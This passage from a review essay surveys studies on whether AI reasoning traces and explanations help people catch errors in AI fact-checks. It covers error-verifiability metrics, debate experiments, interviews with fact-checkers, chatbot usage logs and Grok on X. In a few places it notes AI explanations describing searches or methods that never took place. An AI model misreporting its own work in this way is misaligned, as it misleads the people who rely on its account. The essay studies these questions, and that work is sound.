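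People do not always prefer the style of reasoning that best helps them find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people six styles of reasoning by GPT-5. The most popular style was a plan followed by the steps to carry it out, but with it people located only 57% of the planted errors and reported errors in 19% of the correct solutions. With plain step-by-step text, they located 95.5% of the planted errors and reported errors in 8% of the correct solutions.

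These results need not conflict. Zhou and colleagues presented the same steps in different ways, whereas Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each style, so the text changed too. Lim and colleagues also included factual questions, but planted errors in only two styles for those questions, neither of them plain text. The evidence for plain text's advantage therefore comes from maths and logic problems.

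### When users know something the system does not

A fact-checker's user may have relevant knowledge that the system lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) studied this with 752 people, who predicted whether imaginary job candidates would be hired. Participants made their own prediction, saw one by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could then change theirs. In the second half of the experiment, they also saw a rating of each candidate's personality, which they knew Gemini did not have.

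In that half, people agreed with Gemini 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw a longer version. The extra information improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with the longer version. The reasoning made people use this information somewhat less, but they still made good use of it, so "crowds out" is a strong description.

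A Norvale resident who knows that the libraries in the 2016 article are still open might similarly start to doubt it if the fact-checker's reasoning about the article sounds careful enough.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations led people to rely more on a fairly accurate AI system but did not improve their own average accuracy.

### A measure of whether justifications expose errors

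In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu and colleagues propose a measure called error verifiability, which tests whether a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater first judges an answer without its justification, and a rater then judges it with the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups:

| Answer | First judgment | Correct judgment with the justification |
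|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepted | Accept |
| Right | Rejected | Accept |
| Wrong | Accepted | Reject |
| Wrong | Rejected | Reject |

The score is the average of the four groups' success rates, each with equal weight. It is closely related to the acceptance gap. If *A* is the average acceptance rate for the two groups of right answers and *B* is the average for the two groups of wrong ones, then

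error verifiability = (1 + *A* − *B*) / 2

A score of 0.5 means a gap of zero, and a score of 1 means a gap of one. Because each group counts equally, the score does not depend on how often the system is right.

The measure also addresses a weakness of the ordinary gap, which can be large even for users who ignore the system. If such a user makes the same judgment both times, the success rates in the four groups are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the justification scores 0.5 however much the user already knew.

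Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters and let them reason before the first judgment but not the second. A rater's two judgments could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the justification, so changes in the score are more informative than its level.

They compared these raters with 19 students who judged answers to maths problems. Agreement was moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them, so the justifications did not help people who could already check the maths.

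### What raised the score

More accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. Making uncertain answers sound less confident did not help much, because the wrong answers were often not among the uncertain ones. Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications while keeping the answers the same.

| Rewriting method | Change on maths problems | Change on factual questions |
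|---|---|---|
| Clearer, simpler or more formal style | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Reflect-and-rephrase | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Oracle-rephrase | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Reflect-and-rephrase compares an answer with several others the model gave to the same question, then rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. It worked for maths but not reliably for factual questions. Oracle-rephrase splits the justification into factual claims, has a stronger model check each one, and marks those that look doubtful. Its largest gain, 0.086, corresponds to widening the gap by about 0.17.

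Neither method makes a justification more faithful. The added warnings describe checks made after the model had answered, so those checks did not affect the answer. The warnings help because they give the reader new information about whether the answer is right.

Oracle-rephrase is also of limited use to a fact-checker because it needs a second, better fact-checker, which could give the verdict itself. The method makes more sense when the second system can check individual statements well but cannot judge the whole claim.

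### Two-sided arguments about health claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested two-sided explanations more directly on factual claims. In the study, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random. Participants judged each claim before and after the arguments, and could ask questions over three rounds.

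Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice. The benefit of debate over one-sided advice was clear for people with mainstream views about COVID-19, but not for sceptics (p = 0.2).

The published results also show that the one-sided advice was very persuasive but did not help people tell when the adviser was right. Before the advice, people's judgments matched the adviser's side in 62% of the sessions where the adviser was right and 39% of those where it was wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 84% and 63%. Both rose by more than 20 points, and the gap between them barely changed.

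As in earlier experiments, the comparison depends on how often the system is right. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate adviser, one-sided advice would lead to better average accuracy than debate when

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*) > 0.70

This gives *p* > 0.70, so the break-even point is about the same as in Si and colleagues' comparison of explanations with passages. The similarity is probably partly coincidental, since the tasks were so different.

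Neither Si and colleagues' two-sided arguments nor these debates came with a verdict. In the exam experiment, people saw the model's answer along with the arguments about it, which is closer to how a fact-checker might use such arguments. Two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of right answers by 6 points and of wrong answers by 11, compared with one-sided explanations.

The quality of the opposing argument probably matters. In an example from the exam study, the argument against a correct answer mostly lists mistakes that someone might have made. Such weak objections may suggest to readers that the answer is right, but a model that can argue well for either side would not give them this clue. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that models' arguments for and against an answer shifted people's ratings even on common-sense questions, which readers should have been able to judge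 for themselves.

### From exam problems to factual claims

Of these experiments, only the one on COVID-19 claims involved fact-checking, and it used arguments rather than reasoning traces. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues included general factual questions, which are fairly similar to fact-checking. The others used exam problems, school maths, moral judgments or hiring decisions.

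A solution to a maths problem or logic puzzle contains almost everything needed to check it, at least for a reader who knows the methods. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 72.5% of law-school admission questions correctly when they saw a language model's explanations, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its predictions. People were also most likely to recover from the model's wrong answers when they saw explanations, though they still did so less than half the time. These encouraging results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer.

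A reasoning trace about a factual claim can be logical and still rest on a false statement or a misread source. Readers need the source to detect these errors, so traces may help less in fact-checking than they seemed to with exam problems. The failure of reflect-and-rephrase on factual questions also suggests this.

Omissions could be harder to notice in fact-checking than in moral arguments. Readers of a moral argument can sometimes use the picture and description in front of them to work out which step is missing. In Greta Warren and colleagues' tea-bag example, only someone who opened the evidence could have known what the explanation had left out.

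## Evidence from professional fact-checkers and everyday use

In most of these experiments, participants judged claims that a researcher had chosen, and they usually received a small fee. Professional fact-checkers have more reason to be careful, because they must defend their verdicts to editors and readers. People on social media ask chatbots about posts they have just seen, and they are not paid to read the answers.

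### What professional fact-checkers want explained

In June and July 2024, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents for *Show Me the Work* (2025). Eight worked for fact-checking organisations, and two were freelance investigative journalists.

They wanted to see both the evidence and the reasoning. For the evidence, they asked for links to sources, preferably primary ones such as official records, and for the exact passage or video frame a verdict was based on. One American journalist would "still click through to each of those sources" before using a system's answer, whereas most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link.

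The fact-checkers wanted a description of the system's reasoning that they could compare with their own work, such as which posts it had searched, which keywords it had used and why it had chosen a document. They were less keen on technical detail. The same journalist recalled a tool whose makers explained it with something like a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. Nine of the ten stressed replicability, which means giving readers enough detail to repeat the check.

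Eight fact-checkers wanted systems to explain their uncertainty. A Polish fact-checker said that a bare score of 70% would only make them more sceptical. The fact-checker would rather know the reason for the score, for example that a key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. But scores can sway professionals. An Indian fact-checker who was about 50% sure that something was AI-generated felt more confident once a detection tool agreed.

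Few of the study's participants raised faithfulness (three according to its summary table, four according to its text). Three would accept an explanation that did not reflect a tool's inner workings, as long as they could understand it and pass it on to readers. The American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology".

These views can be reconciled. If a tool points to a visible flaw in a faked video, readers can check the flaw even if something else triggered the verdict. But nobody can repeat a search that never took place, so the sentence about inaccessible sources that Truong and Tian's system adds to its articles would mislead a fact-checker. Replicability therefore requires a faithful record of the search, though not of everything inside the model.

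Fact-checkers' own articles also leave out some of their thinking. Several fact-checkers struggled to say how they reach a verdict, and one mentioned instinct. Another said that research "can be chaotic" while the article must proceed step by step. As safeguards, colleagues check the work and readers can open the sources.

What the ten interviewees say they want may not improve their judgment. The journalists in Schmitt and colleagues' experiment were hardly more accurate with an automated system than without one.

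### How often people question a chatbot's answer

Usage records show what people do when no researcher has set them a task. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each one. The conversations covered all kinds of subjects, and people had either shared them publicly or agreed to let researchers collect them.

In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies into three groups:

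- Checking, which means asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?").
- Challenging, which means disputing the answer or proposing a correction.
- Accepting, which means carrying on without doing either.

Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. One person reviewed 200 replies that a model had labeled "checking" and 200 it had labeled "challenging", and agreed with 89% of the first set of labels and 92% of the second. Nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

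Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were right, so the acceptance gap could fall anywhere in a wide range. If 10% of the answers were wrong and every questioned answer counts as rejected, the gap could be as high as 0.79 or as low as −0.32. It would be 0.79 if users questioned all the wrong answers, which would mean they also questioned 21% of the right ones. It would be −0.32 if they questioned only right answers, which would mean they questioned 32% of them.

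The records are also weak evidence of what users privately believe. A user who continues the conversation may believe the answer, doubt it silently or have looked it up elsewhere, and all three count as accepting it. The data also leave out the last answer in a conversation if the user doesn't reply, so they miss anyone who asks whether a claim is true, reads the answer and leaves. Many people probably use a fact-checker that way.

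The answers often appealed to authority without giving a way to check it. A keyword search found phrases such as "research shows" or "experts say" in 31.9% of them, but web addresses in only 1.33%. The 31.9% figure is probably nearer 21%, because about a third of the matches in a small manual check were false alarms. The web address figure may also be misleading, since the released records do not always preserve the sources that users saw.

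Users checked and challenged answers more often when the answers invoked an authority or included links. Some users may have received a link because they had already asked for a source, so this does not show that links make people suspicious. Displayed reasoning had no consistent association with checking or challenging. When answers displayed reasoning, the balance between the two shifted towards challenging in the publicly shared conversations and towards checking in the others.

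### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Users of the social network X can tag xAI's chatbot, Grok, to ask about any post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (*@Grok Is This True?*, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. According to the news site Indicator, the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X was "@grok is this true?"

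Most people who tried Grok seem not to have made a habit of it. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges from its first three months and found that 76.8% of users had asked it only one question of any kind. The median reply had 44 views.

Renault and colleagues also compared the chatbots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the professionals agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that in a later version of the study, which used 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the professionals.

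The professionals agreed with one another only slightly more often than Grok agreed with them, so the 57.9% figure does not measure Grok's accuracy. The low agreement also makes over-reliance hard to measure outside the laboratory. Experimenters choose claims with a known answer, but experts disagree about the right verdict for many real posts.

*Do Androids Dream of Corrective Tweets?* (2026) reports that Grok is least accurate when a piece of misinformation first appears and improves as experts weigh in. Bobek and colleagues found that people typically asked Grok to verify a post about six hours after it appeared. Community Notes, which are corrections that X displays once enough users with differing views rate them helpful, usually arrived some 15 hours after the request. Many people may therefore be asking Grok while it is still unreliable and they have little else to check it against.

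The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found errors of this kind when it asked several chatbots about current claims in 2026. Grok described an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as showing a real arson attack in London.

Wack and Warren examined Grok's answers to a sample of requests from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. Most of these checks were not replicable by the standards of the professionals in the interviews. The vague references resemble the unnamed research that seemed to make some of Sergeeva and colleagues' "poor" explanations persuasive.

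Of the posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. People who question posts on X therefore seem to doubt true ones about as often as false ones, so a fact-checker that wrongly rejects true claims could do a lot of harm. DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines.

Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren observed whether people believed the answers. A request for a fact-check does not necessarily show trust, since some users tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post. Wack and Warren's software classified 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question.

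In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The experiment measured the effect of the fact-check as a whole, so it does not show what the explanation contributed.

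### Fact-checkers with a political leaning

He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested political leaning directly in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and instructed each to reflect its side's views. Each could search only fact-checking sites and news sites from its own side.

The researchers ran two studies with a total of 705 Americans. Participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a chatbot and then rated it again. In the first study, they used each of two chatbots for four headlines, and in the second they chose one of the two. The chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot, the study and whether the headlines were true.

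| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrong verdicts changed trust in true headlines about as much as right ones did. They had less effect on false headlines, and the evidence that they raised trust in those headlines (+0.27) is weak (p = 0.047). No one rated the headlines a second time without a chatbot, but rating them twice cannot by itself explain why trust in true headlines rose after right verdicts and fell after wrong ones.

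Based on the first study's averages, fact-checks would increase trust in true headlines overall if more than about 51% of the verdicts were right (0.96 / 1.89). This break-even point is lower than the roughly 70% in earlier experiments because the comparison is with no fact-check, not with passages or a bare verdict. The estimate is rough because it leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts and because the chatbots tended to make the same mistakes on the same headlines.

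The chatbots' politics had little effect on trust in headlines. In the first study, a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust in true headlines less, but only when the headline was also politically distant from the reader. False headlines showed no such pattern. When people could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

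This seems to conflict with the partisan response to Grok and with DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. In that experiment with 2,144 Americans, attacks on ChatGPT's political neutrality made it less persuasive. The chatbots in He, Horne and Nevo's study were new to the participants, who saw lists of news outlets but were not told that the chatbots were partisan. A known brand or an explicit accusation may matter more than a leaning that people have to infer.

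He, Horne and Nevo's results are more encouraging than DeVerna and colleagues', which showed no overall benefit. The chatbots' accuracy probably explains much of the difference, since the newer ones confirmed at least 80% of the true headlines, while the older ChatGPT model confirmed only 15%.

The newer chatbots also offered much of what the professionals had asked for. They cited sources, and users could open a panel listing the chatbot's searches and the sources it was consulting. People still followed wrong verdicts when they had access to this panel. However, every participant had it, so the experiment cannot show whether it reduced over-reliance. A list of searches also does not show how the model weighed what it found.

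### What outside observers cannot see

Researchers who study Grok on X can see the post, the question and the answer, but not whether the verdict would have changed without the documents Grok found. When Grok called the ambulance picture real, genuine reports of the arson attack may have misled it, or it may have judged the picture by its appearance and cited the reports afterwards. The written explanation could be the same in both cases.

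None of these studies tested whether the chatbots' explanations were faithful, so they cannot show whether unfaithful ones do more harm.

The companies that run the chatbots are better placed to find out. They could rerun the model without the documents behind each answer to test whether its explanation was faithful, then compare what users do after faithful and unfaithful explanations, such as whether they open a source or share the post. When it later becomes clear whether a post was true, the companies could use the same records to measure how often people had acted on a wrong verdict.
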